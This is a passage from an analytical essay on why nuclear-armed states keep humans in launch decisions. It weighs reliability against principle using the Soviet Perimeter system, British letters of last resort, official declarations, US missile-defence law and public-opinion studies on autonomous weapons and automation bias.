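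Korobushin may have been exaggerating to make a point, or using the name Dead Hand loosely for a system that still had people in it. In the interview that Hines and colleagues recorded, he brought up the system when they asked about an American directive that suggested early strikes on the Soviet leadership, and he replied that such a strategy would have been futile. Hines remembered him revealing the system "somewhat spontaneously and with anger".

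Vitalii Kataev, a senior party adviser on strategic weapons, supported Korobushin's account, but he was not a fully independent witness because he had joined in Korobushin's interview, which took place in Kataev's office. The interviewers generally tried to keep their subjects apart so that they would not influence each other's answers, but could not always do so. Kataev may still have had his own knowledge of the design, because the account he gave six months later included details missing from Korobushin's, such as the block that a leader would have to remove.

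Hines concluded that the Soviet Union had very probably deployed the command missiles, and had probably designed the automatic trigger and possibly built a prototype. He was not sure the trigger ever entered full service. Yarynich's later account would explain much of the confusion. He said that before 1985 Soviet engineers designed several systems that could retaliate without human involvement, and that the high command rejected them all. Perimeter kept officers in the bunker, and Yarynich stressed that they "can" launch but are not required to.

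This is the most likely version. It comes from somebody who worked on the system, it fits what Surikov said about a rejected design, and Blair's small team could be Yarynich's duty officers. But Blair's "mechanical procedures" sound more like carrying out an order than making a choice, and Russian accounts still differ. *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, a post on a blog about Russian defence, quotes the retired general Viktor Yesin as confirming that Perimeter works and has been improved. The same blog also summarises an article by Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel, who wrote that the system made decisions independently and that Russia took it off duty in 1995.

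### Reasons for rejecting the automatic design

Surikov gave no reason for Akhromeyev's decision. The closest explanation comes from Danilevich, who became Akhromeyev's assistant for doctrine and strategy in 1984. He told Hines that the idea of an automatic system had been rejected as very dangerous because it could "cause accidental nuclear war with unpredictable consequences".

This is a reliability argument, and it comes from Danilevich, a military insider speaking after the Cold War who had little obvious reason to replace the real motive with a more respectable one. His testimony is less straightforward than this suggests, because earlier in the same interview he had described the Soviet Union building a system in which a missile launched after a massive strike would signal the remaining weapons to fire. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet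 Officials*, quote the view that such systems were "too dangerous and unreliable". That wording comes from the interviewers' summary; in the interview, Danilevich spoke of danger and accidents but did not use the word "unreliable".

He gave a similar reason for adding people to the ordinary launch procedure. Flocks of geese and other things caused false warnings, he said, so firing within the first five or ten minutes of a warning had come to seem problematic. The Soviet Union therefore created a new procedure that involved several people. As in the American response to the faulty chip of 1980, officials gave people more to do because they doubted the machines.

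Danilevich also thought that an automatic system had become unnecessary. Missiles could be ready in seconds, and better early warning gave several leaders time to confer. Mobile missiles and submarines would be very hard to destroy, and any of several command centres could send the order. All of this lowers *m*, which makes a machine less valuable regardless of any principle about who decides. Korobushin was similarly confident in the ordinary system. He said that an order reached every launch site from Moscow in 13 seconds, so the leaders could spend more than ten minutes deciding and still be able to respond. That may be why he advised against the trigger.

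Rivalry within the Soviet system is another possible motive for rejecting the design. Those who approved it came from a missile institute and the party's military-industry side, while those who rejected it were soldiers. Burr and Savranskaya describe defence industry leaders who used their influence to build weapons that the armed forces did not want. Akhromeyev told Hines that in the early 1970s the General Staff had set out to gain absolute control over nuclear weapons and prevent unauthorised use. An officer with that aim could dislike a self-launching system because it took control from the General Staff, regardless of whether a human or a machine gained that control.

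None of these men argued that a machine should be barred from making the decision no matter how well it works. When Thompson asked what would happen if an unlikely series of accidents fooled Perimeter, Yarynich answered that at least one person could still stop it. He was treating the officer as a check on errors. Yarynich also praised the system because "we remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military", which is nearly the opposite of the argument from accountability. A leader could say he had only switched the system on, and the officer in the bunker could say he had only followed the procedure.

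### Why detecting explosions is a harder test for the reliability explanation

A machine that waits for nuclear explosions should make far fewer mistakes than one that fires on early warning. The moon can send back a radar echo, and sunlight on clouds can look like a rocket, but neither shakes the ground nor raises radiation levels. An earthquake would set off only some of the sensors. Perimeter also required a loss of contact with the war room and a prior decision to switch the system on. Asked whether an earthquake could trigger it by accident, Korobushin told the interviewers that the system was off except in a crisis.

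Keeping the system off most of the time makes the standard for automation much easier to meet. Suppose that a crisis serious enough to activate it comes once every ten years and lasts 30 days. The system is then on for about 0.8% of the time. With the earlier illustrative values, a state that cares only about errors should automate if mistaken launches come less than once in 45,000 years. A machine that is always on would have to run for 45,000 years between errors, but this one would need to run for only about 370. (The calculation assumes that real attacks come only while the system is on, that the officers would fail to act in one real attack in five, and that they would stop nine false alarms in ten.)

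If designers believed they could meet that standard and the high command still insisted on officers, its choice would be evidence for the principle explanation. But Danilevich's fear of accidental war suggests that the high command did not believe the standard could be met. Doubt was reasonable because the safeguards share some possible causes of failure. A Soviet warhead that exploded by accident near a command post could set off every sensor and cut the communications too. Such an accident is most likely in a crisis, when forces are on alert and the system is on.

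Sensors would also be unable to tell whether a few explosions were a limited strike or an unauthorised launch. The Soviet Union publicly threatened to answer a single nuclear weapon with its whole arsenal, but Danilevich told Hines that this threat was propaganda and that in a real case "we would have gathered together to discuss what to do". Soviet leaders seem to have wanted to make a choice that no sensor could make for them, which is part of the explanation based on principle. However, Perimeter was meant for a situation in which none of those leaders could discuss a response.

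It is unclear how much of a check the officers in the bunker would have provided. Thompson points out that an officer there would be cut off underground, with evidence that an enemy had destroyed his country and a checklist he had trained to follow. He might launch nearly every time. Yarynich would not say whether he would have pushed the button himself.

If the officers were that obedient, they would stop few false alarms but would also rarely fail to retaliate in a real attack. Suppose they stopped one false alarm in 10 and failed to act in one real attack in 50. The threshold for automating would be one mistaken launch in 50,000 years, almost the same as before. An obedient officer behaves much like a machine, so the state gains very little by replacing the officer with one. Keeping such officers is therefore weaker evidence for a principle than the quality of the sensors alone would suggest.

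If Korobushin and Kataev were right, however, the Soviet Union did let a machine make the final decision, though only after a person had switched it on. That would mean the Soviets had no absolute bar on automatic launch. The reliability explanation predicts roughly this arrangement, in which the machine takes over when attack is most likely, the evidence is strongest and the people who would normally decide are probably dead. A defender of the principle could reply that the person who switched the machine on had already made the decision. But that person would not have known whether an attack would come, or what kind.

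### American commanders and British submarines

The United States dealt with the same problem mainly through the kind of predelegation Eisenhower had approved. Blair wrote that versions of it lasted from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and presumably continued. Under conditions much like Perimeter's, commanders could use this authority when they had lost contact with the national authorities and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Blair considered this the American counterpart to the Soviet system, relying less on technology and more on "distribution of launching authority".

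From 1961 to 1990 the United States also kept a command aircraft in the air at all times. Its crew could order missiles to launch if an attack destroyed the command posts on the ground. The Americans had command missiles, and seismic and radiation sensors for detecting nuclear explosions around the world, but they never tried to connect these parts into an automatic system. Thompson says they feared accidents, but he doesn't quote an official who gave that reason, so this is weaker evidence of motive than Danilevich's remarks about the Soviet decision.

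The United States kept crews in the air for almost three decades so that someone would be alive to give a launch order. This must have cost a great deal, so the country was not simply choosing the cheapest way to send an order. But the crews could also choose between options and talk to surviving forces, which no machine of the time could do well. And because an aircraft in flight was hard to find and destroy, an automatic trigger would have added little to the chance of retaliation.

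In Britain, each new prime minister writes letters by hand to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay in safes on board, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. Their contents are secret, but the options are widely reported to include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the choice to the commander and placing the submarine under an ally's command. A commander would open the letter only after concluding that the government was gone, reportedly through checks that include listening for BBC radio.

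This arrangement does not depend on early-warning sensors. A submarine that the enemy cannot find can wait for hours or days while its commander confirms what has happened, and it needs a crew anyway. Britain's choice to keep people in control is therefore weak evidence for either explanation, and the same is true of any other state whose submarines are safe at sea.

Britain's letters of last resort show how little a human may have to decide during an attack. A prime minister who writes "retaliate" decides without knowing who will attack or why. The submarine's commander then has to judge only whether the condition has been met, which is close to the job that Perimeter's designers gave to sensors. If the letter instead leaves the choice to the commander, someone does weigh the particular attack, but that person is an unelected naval officer. Once the government is gone, no elected leader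 can make the decision with knowledge of the attack.

### Whether states gave up political control but kept human control

Under these arrangements, states seem to have let somebody other than a living political leader order a launch when survival required it, but most likely none let a machine do so. If states treated human control as more important than political control, that would be good evidence for the principle explanation.

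The pattern fits the United States best. British prime ministers kept some political control, since they could leave binding instructions. Soviet leaders may have had less control to give up. According to Danilevich, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev took part in a 1972 exercise in which the military asked him to press a button and order a retaliatory strike. His hand trembled, and he repeatedly asked the defence minister whether it was really an exercise. Danilevich said political leaders took no part in any nuclear exercise from then until 1990 and left the military to write the scenarios. In Blair's account, the General Staff, not the party leadership, activated Perimeter in the 1984 test.

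Formal rules can also make political control look firmer than it is. Thompson reports that McNamara ordered coded locks on American nuclear weapons in 1962, and that Strategic Air Command set all the codes to zeros. Blair wrote in 1993 that the American and Russian armed forces each held all the codes needed to order an all-out attack. When a government already depended this heavily on its officers, giving them emergency authority was a smaller step than the formal rules suggest.

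Officers may also have been good enough, and easier to trust than a machine. Armed forces already knew how to select officers, train them and test their obedience. They could protect a few in a bunker or an aircraft, and an officer might notice a fault that no designer had foreseen. An automatic system would need testing under conditions that nobody could create, and the risk that a well-trained officer would refuse to launch may have seemed small by comparison.

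Soviet secrecy made a machine even less useful. Certain retaliation is valuable mainly because it deters an enemy from attacking, but the enemy has to know about it. The Soviet military did not tell the United States about Perimeter, and Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator when the system was built, said that nobody had told him either. The high command could have made its threats more believable by building an automatic system and announcing it. Since it kept the system secret, replacing the officers with a machine would have gained it little beyond removing the chance that they might refuse to launch.

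This explanation accounts for all three countries' choices without any principle about machines, and it fits the reasons Danilevich and Yarynich gave. A principle would be a better explanation if a state had expected its officers to die or refuse to launch, trusted its machine, and still rejected it. The Soviet Union came closest, but it found a way to keep officers alive underground and apparently never trusted the machine.

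Akhromeyev could have explained what he would have done with a machine he trusted, but he died in 1991. Hines interviewed him in February of that year, almost two years before Korobushin became the first interviewee to reveal the system.

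## Declarations, statutes and court rulings on human control

Akhromeyev and his American counterparts left almost no record of what they would have done with a machine they trusted. Between 2022 and 2026, however, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states publicly supported human control of nuclear weapons or of decisions to use them. Israel and North Korea had taken no clear position by October 2025, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from a Stockholm peace research institute.

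What matters most in each text is whether the promise would lapse once machines became reliable.

### What governments promised

Several of the promises come from papers governments submitted to the conferences that member states hold every few years to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Arms Control Association has collected the main texts.

| Text | What people must control | How firm the wording is |
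|---|---|---|
| US, British and French NPT paper, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | A commitment to "maintain" control |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same, for a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | "In all cases" |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The two leaders "affirmed the need" |
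| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Carrying out the president's decisions | AI "should not compromise" this principle |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" | "Essential" |
| Indian foreign secretary, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | They "will remain" under human control |
| Russian NPT report, 2026 | The field of nuclear weapons, where human judgement plays a "decisive role" | Describes what Russia does now |
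| US NPT report, May 2026 | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions | "In all cases" |

None of these commitments is conditional on the present limits of machines. The British government came closest to ruling out such a condition in its 2022 defence AI strategy, where it promised human political control at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems".

Section 1638 is the only statute among the eight. Congress called the requirement for "positive human actions" a principle, as the principle explanation would predict. But it wrote the section as a statement of policy with the words "should not", which is weaker than a ban. The Biden administration went further in an October 2024 framework for national security agencies, which prohibited using AI to remove the human from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions (quoted in DiNapoli, 2026, *The End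 of the Loop*).

General Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, made the clearest conditional statement. He told a military newspaper in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". According to Su and colleagues, who translated the interview, he explained that even the AI his forces were introducing for routine work had not yet been "fully studied and worked out". That is an argument about reliability, and "currently" leaves room for a different answer later. Karakaev also said that nuclear weapons need constant human attention because of their "colossal power". This could be a principle about who decides, but a government that cared only about errors would also be most careful where an error would do the most damage.

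Russia's diplomats gave a different reason that month, accountability. In a comment to the United Nations on military AI, they described the human decision-maker as the one who bears responsibility for using force. China's white paper likewise called for human beings to "take the ultimate responsibility". However, neither statement was specifically about nuclear launch, and the Chinese government added that human control would prevent "unauthorized actions", which could include those of disobedient officers as well as faulty software.

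### How much the wording proves

Governments have little reason to announce a condition on human control, even if they have one in mind. A president who promised human control "until the machines are good enough" would alarm the public and encourage rivals to start work on automatic launch. If a government with a firm principle would leave out any condition 95% of the time, and a government worried only about errors would do so 70% of the time, each unconditional text would multiply the odds in favour of a principle by less than 1.4.

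The texts are also not independent. The American, British and French governments wrote theirs together. States at a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea then reused that wording, which Pakistan and the same three governments endorsed there. Counting each text as separate evidence would exaggerate how much they show.

Continuity between American administrations is better evidence. The Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI, yet in May 2026 it repeated the promise the Biden administration made in 2022. AI improved enormously in those four years, and neither administration made the promise depend on how well AI performed.

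The Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration repeated the promise without those four words. Read strictly, the new version could allow a machine to handle some critical steps as long as a person took part in others. The change may be only stylistic, and no official appears to have explained it.

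American policy is less strict about autonomous weapons in general. The Pentagon requires only that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. So the United States does not seem to hold that a person must make every decision to kill. If it has a principle, it is specific to nuclear weapons. The reliability explanation also accounts for this difference, because a mistaken nuclear launch would be far worse than a mistaken drone strike.

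The biggest weakness of all these promises as evidence is that governments have given up so little by making them, since no nuclear-armed state is known to want automatic launch today. Outsiders also cannot check whether a government is keeping its promise, because a state could switch from human approval to automatic launch by changing software that foreign inspectors would never see.

### What the promises would allow

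The 2022 American, British and French paper requires human involvement in carrying out a decision, so it would rule out the rejected Soviet design, in which sensors would have launched the command missiles without any officer. The Biden–Xi statement and India's promise might not rule it out, because they cover only the decision, and a government could argue that a leader had already made that decision by switching the system on.

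Section 1638 requires people to act when the armed forces carry out a president's decision, but its passage on human action does not cover the assessment that leads to the decision. The broader American promises cover "informing" the president but don't specify how much of that work a person must do. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who in March 2026 called AI "integral" to the command's mission.

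States have not agreed on what any of these terms mean. The Arms Control Association reports that the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to implement or enforce the principle. Su and colleagues also found that American officials use "nuclear command, control and communications" for a large set of infrastructure, from warning sensors to planning, while in China the term refers mainly to software.

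DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that "human in the loop" is too vague to be a legal standard. He illustrates this with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed without the driver's approval. The driver is in the loop if the loop means driving as a whole, but on the loop, as a supervisor, if it means only keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. The phrase also sets no minimum for what the person must know or do, so a president who approved a computer's recommendation in ten seconds, with no other source of information, would still be in the loop.

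Officials have already used this flexibility. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of NORAD, told senators that the armed forces had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop so that they could act at "the speed of relevance". He said machines would do what they could and would identify the areas where people had to be "ethically, morally making those decisions". He was not talking specifically about nuclear launch, but his answer suggests that an official can judge machines by their performance for most tasks and still reserve a few decisions for people on moral grounds.

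None of the promises guarantees the person enough time to make a real choice, so all of them are compatible with launch on warning. In the 1980s the plaintiff in *Johnson v. Weinberger*, a lawsuit against Reagan's defence secretary, argued that launch on warning in effect gave the decision to computers. Garwin similarly complained that the decision-maker is left to endorse the sensor readings. The courts dismissed the case, but the dismissal is not evidence that people were in control, because it does not establish how much choice a president would really have. The lawsuit also does not show why the government kept a president in the process, since the argument was the plaintiff's.

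If the plaintiff was right, the United States had kept a person in the launch decision in name only. That would count against the principle explanation more than the reliability explanation, because a few minutes might be enough for a government that wanted only a last check for obvious errors.

### Why nuclear powers voted against human control at the UN

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to nine with 44 abstentions. Mexico proposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The resolution demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications, including any systems that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons.

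The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, all nuclear-armed, voted against the resolution. The other three opponents were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, notes that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained. India and Pakistan did not vote against it.

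These votes are weaker evidence against the principle explanation than they look. The United States, Britain and France rejected a demand very close to their own 2022 promise, but they had reasons to object that have nothing to do with machines. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the General Assembly began by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody uses them. Governments that intend to keep their weapons might oppose that framing whatever they think about AI.

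The American delegation also objected to international rules for AI, saying that a companion resolution on military AI risked creating "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" of the technology. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the vote on nuclear command as part of the same outlook, though the quoted objection was not about the nuclear resolution. The United States and Russia have since taken a similar position on non-nuclear autonomous weapons. In November 2026 their opposition helped weaken an agreement at UN talks, as CNA reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

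States without nuclear weapons have also blocked language on human control. In 2023 the United States was seeking support for a political declaration on military AI, and an early version included a sentence about keeping people in control of nuclear use. Su and colleagues report that officials from non-nuclear states questioned it, partly because they feared that endorsing human control would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. The final declaration left the sentence out. These states' objections are not evidence that they wanted machines to decide, and the 2025 votes are similarly poor evidence of what the nuclear powers believe about machines.

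The votes show the promises are limited. Nuclear powers were willing to state a rule for themselves but not to accept one written by other states, even in a non-binding resolution. The General Assembly also put the issue on the agenda for the session that began in September 2026, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

### The missile-defence law of 1987

An older American law may be more informative, because obeying it could make a weapon less effective. Congress restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative, the shield against Soviet missiles that the Reagan administration was developing, in section 224 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987). The section bars every federal agency from planning, funding or supporting command systems that would let certain defences open fire "except by affirmative human decision at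 an appropriate level of authority".

The law applies only to defences that attack ballistic missiles in the boost phase, while the engines are burning, or in the post-boost phase, while the missile is releasing its warheads. Congress therefore required human control over the defences that leave people the least time to exercise it. The boost phase of a long-range missile lasts about three to five minutes, and on Blair's timeline for a Russian attack, the American warning teams give their first judgement four minutes after launch.

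Section 224 still appears to be in force. A government compilation from February 2025 includes it and marks a neighbouring section as repealed. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* shows that Congress repealed several older missile-defence provisions in December 2024 but records no repeal of Section 224. The section's heading refers to the Strategic Defense Initiative, which no longer exists, but the ban covers strategic defence in general.

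The law appears to support the principle explanation. An interceptor fired by mistake would usually do much less harm than a nuclear missile, so a state that cared only about errors should be readier to automate it. Suppose that attacks still come once in 1,000 years, a mistaken interception does a tenth as much harm as a timely one does good, and people would respond too late to nine attacks in ten but would stop nine false alarms in ten. In the model, such a state should automate interception once false alarms come less than once in 100 years, compared with once in 45,000 years for nuclear launch. Congress banned interceptors from firing automatically, however rare false alarms became.

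However, warning in 1987 may not have met even the easier standard. A boost-phase defence has to act on satellite data before ground radars can detect the missiles, so it cannot wait for a second type of sensor to confirm the attack. Lynn had expected one false alarm a year from the early satellites. Computer scientists such as Parnas doubted that anyone could make the shield's software trustworthy. A mistaken shot could also have destroyed a Soviet space rocket and started a crisis, which would make the harm larger than in the example.

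Congress attached detailed findings to a nearby section about a research centre but gave no reasons for section 224, so the statute does not settle the question. Some members may have acted on a principle about machines, while others may have distrusted the software or wanted to constrain a programme they opposed.

### Golden Dome as a test

President Trump's Golden Dome programme, a planned missile shield that would include interceptors in orbit, has made the old law relevant again. Space Systems Command, the part of the US Space Force that is buying the interceptors, wants them to be able to hit missiles in the boost phase and work with AI. In late 2025 and early 2026 it awarded 20 agreements to 12 companies, with a demonstration due by 2028. Section 224 already seems to apply to the boost-phase part of this work, because it restricts planning and funding for the development of command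 systems.

Some people working on missile defence think that human approval would be too slow. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argued in August 2025 that Golden Dome needs command systems that make decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Dan Wald, who directs AI at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, suggested to Defense One (2025) that people could move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", where they would supervise the firing rather than approve each shot.

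For boost-phase interceptors, Porter's proposal seems plainly incompatible with section 224. Wald's probably is too, since a person who merely fails to stop a shot has not made an affirmative decision to fire. But the law doesn't specify how long before the shot the decision must come, or whether one decision can cover many missiles. Government lawyers could argue that an officer who turns on automatic firing in a crisis has made the affirmative decision the law requires. The same argument could make an automatic version of Perimeter look like a system under human control.

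A newer law is broader but has a different purpose. PolicyRisk's *Prohibition on Privatized or Subscription-based Missile Defense Intercept Capabilities* reproduces a section of the US Code under which only federal officials and members of the armed forces may decide to engage a missile. Read literally, this would stop a machine from making that decision at any stage of the missile's flight. But Congress was trying to keep private companies from running interceptors as a paid service. Like Truman's decision to keep the bomb from the generals, the law is mainly about which people may decide.

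Advocates of new legislation also rely on more than moral principle. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asks Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force, and argues that this would preserve military effectiveness. It accepts that autonomy has value, including in helping commanders decide faster, but considers the risks too great to leave without a legal minimum.

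Golden Dome could therefore provide better evidence than another declaration would. If orbital interceptors become accurate enough that waiting for a person mainly lets missiles through, keeping section 224 will weaken the defence. If Congress kept it anyway, and the administration did not use interpretation to avoid its requirements, that would support the principle explanation. Repealing it because the sensors had improved would suggest that the rule had been about reliability. Even then, Congress might refuse to let a machine launch nuclear missiles, because it could accept automatic defence but want a person to decide on retaliation.

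## Surveys and experiments on automated weapons and trust in machines

Congress may one day have to choose between keeping a person in charge of orbital interceptors and making the interceptors work better. Researchers can already pose a similar choice to the public by describing a weapon that makes fewer mistakes without human control and asking whether people still object to it.

The model for these studies is "Atomic Aversion", which the political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2013. They asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on the same target, and varied how likely each was to succeed. Someone who rejects nuclear weapons on principle should keep choosing the conventional strike even when it is less likely to work. Many respondents switched to the nuclear strike, which suggested that much of the public's dislike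 of nuclear weapons depended on the expected consequences.

### Objections to machines that make fewer mistakes

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, used a similar method to study autonomous weapons. In June 2022 they asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-backed operation against insurgents in Nigeria. A commander could strike a suspected training camp with either of two drones. A human pilot would choose the target for one, and a computer program for the other. The researchers varied the stated risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents.

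| Stated risk to civilians | Odds of choosing the autonomous drone, compared with the row above | Approximate share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 times as high | 13% |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | 10.2 times as high | 60% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 1.2 times as high (not statistically significant) | 65% |

The researchers reported the 7%. The other percentages are rough conversions from the odds.

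When the risks were equal, nearly nine in ten people chose the drone with a human pilot, although concern for civilian deaths alone gave them no reason to prefer either drone. Some may have thought the pilot more likely to complete the mission, but many seem to have wanted a human for other reasons. For most of them this preference was weak, because a modest safety advantage for the other drone changed the majority's choice. A large enough benefit could outweigh the preference, as with the fixed cost *K* in the earlier model.

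About a third kept choosing the pilot even after reading that this made civilian deaths much more likely. They behaved as if they ruled out machines absolutely, although some may not have believed the figures. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, people guessed that the autonomous drone had about a 55% chance of hitting the wrong target, compared with 37% for the piloted one. Those who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the pilot.

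The experiment did not support the argument from accountability. People who read that the risks were equal and that officers would be held responsible for unlawful deaths were no more willing to choose the autonomous drone. In a separate survey of 1,037 people, 57% said it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but those who believed this were no less likely to choose the drone. Accountability may matter more to governments, whose members would have to answer for a launch, than to people choosing a drone in a survey.

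Moral discomfort did have some effect. The researchers questioned 836 of the original respondents again a month later and found that those most concerned about human dignity had been less likely to choose the autonomous drone. One respondent wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands". Concern about dignity made less difference among people who had read that the autonomous drone was safer.

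Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found a more persistent aversion in nine studies published in 2018 as "People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions". Participants disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. They disliked it even when the decision turned out well. This is a weaker test than varying the error rate, because someone can welcome a good result and still think the machine was lucky. The participants' reason might also no longer apply if people came to believe that machines could think and feel.

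People who prefer a human even when a machine performs better aren't necessarily acting on principle. Woods (2022), a law review article, argues that people routinely prefer worse-performing humans to better-performing machines, including in the military, and that this bias harms them. A biased person and a principled one would both choose the human pilot, but only the principled one would still defend the choice after seeing the harm it caused.

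People's stated reasons also depend on how researchers ask. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka cite a 2020 Ipsos poll in which 66% of those who opposed autonomous weapons said the weapons would "cross a moral line", while 42% worried about technical malfunctions. But in the researchers' own experiment, people who preferred the pilot explained why in their own words, and most of those who had received no risk figures wrote about mistakes. People readily endorse a moral objection when someone offers it, but many set it aside when the machine is safer, which is a reason for caution about moral language in government declarations.

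### Evidence from other countries and other weapons

*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports a further experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks had similar effects in all four countries, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary from Peace Research Center Prague, which Smetana heads. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall.

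Public support for autonomous weapons also depends on their military usefulness. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2015 experiment in the United States. Support was 61% when the researchers presented the weapons as protecting American soldiers and working better than the alternatives, but 41% when they presented them as offensive and no more effective. Support also rose when respondents read that other countries or armed groups were developing such weapons. If a principle against these weapons weakens when rivals ignore it, it would give a government little reason to hold out in an arms race.

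Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, directly measured support for the principle. In January 2026 they surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China, Britain and France. They asked how far people agreed with three similar statements, one of which was that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Respondents then rated six military uses of AI, from satellite image analysis to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

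The fully autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, but only in Britain did its average rating fall below the middle of the seven-point scale. Agreement with the principle was almost unrelated to views of military AI as a whole, but it did predict lower support for the autonomous system, with a standardised coefficient of −0.17. The coefficient for believing that AI benefits society was 0.74. People therefore hold the principle as a distinct attitude and apply it to roughly the cases its defenders have in mind, but general enthusiasm for AI predicts much better what they will accept.

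All of these studies concern conventional weapons. In the drone experiment, the researchers gave people error rates and said the figures came from previous operations. No government could have such figures for a machine that launches nuclear weapons, so the experiment removes the doubt that matters most to the reliability explanation. People who would accept a machine with a proven safety record might still reject one whose designers could only promise that it was safe. A mistake with nuclear weapons would also do far more harm, which could strengthen both the moral objection and the fear of error.

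### Automation bias and the person who approves

A person who approves each launch can catch a machine's mistakes only if they are willing to disagree with it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this willingness in a study, published in 2024, of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes and extends the study.

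Each person practised five times and then classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and the person could keep their first choice or change it. The researchers randomly varied three things:

- whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst
- whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or was still going through it
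- whether the recommendation was right

People in the full sample were more likely to change their answer when the adviser had been extensively tested. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the most knowledgeable came closest to trusting it as much as it deserved.

In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers only about 60% as often as the comparison group. They changed them in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, and whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference. The comparison group changed their answers at almost the same rate whether or not the adviser was well tested.

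People in the comparison group switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 9% of 1,592 easier trials, in which they could have checked the answer themselves. About half the advice was wrong by design, so they probably followed nearly a fifth of the wrong advice. However, they changed their answers about as often after advice from a human (11.1% of cases) as after advice from an AI (12.1%), and the difference was not statistically significant, so some of what looks like automation bias may be a general readiness to take advice.

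Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training helps people to trust machines appropriately, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Skill is another possible explanation. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the comparison group only 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Officers who assess missile warnings are highly trained, but none has practised on a real nuclear attack.

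Automation bias may worsen as machines improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the illustrative model, *h*, the share of false alarms that a person stops, would then fall along with *r*, the number of false alarms. Suppose that false alarms fall from one in 100 years to one in 1,000, and that *h* falls from 0.9 to 0.3 because people have stopped checking. The person would prevent one-thirtieth as many mistaken launches each year, compared with one-tenth if *h* had stayed at 0.9. On the reliability explanation, the case for keeping a person could weaken faster than the machine improves.

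People can also reject a machine's correct output, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. A human check can therefore add errors as well as remove them.

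Automation bias could leave a president formally in charge of a launch while a machine in effect decided it, as in the extreme command chain that Lin imagines. The president could approve the machine's recommendation without further explanation, but to refuse it would need a reason to think the machine was wrong, while the advisers on the call were looking at the same conclusion.

The value of the president's judgement depends on how differently they treat correct and mistaken launch recommendations. A president who approved 98% of the correct ones and 95% of the mistaken ones would stop only one false launch in 20. If they approved both at the same rate, their judgement would add nothing, however often they refused.

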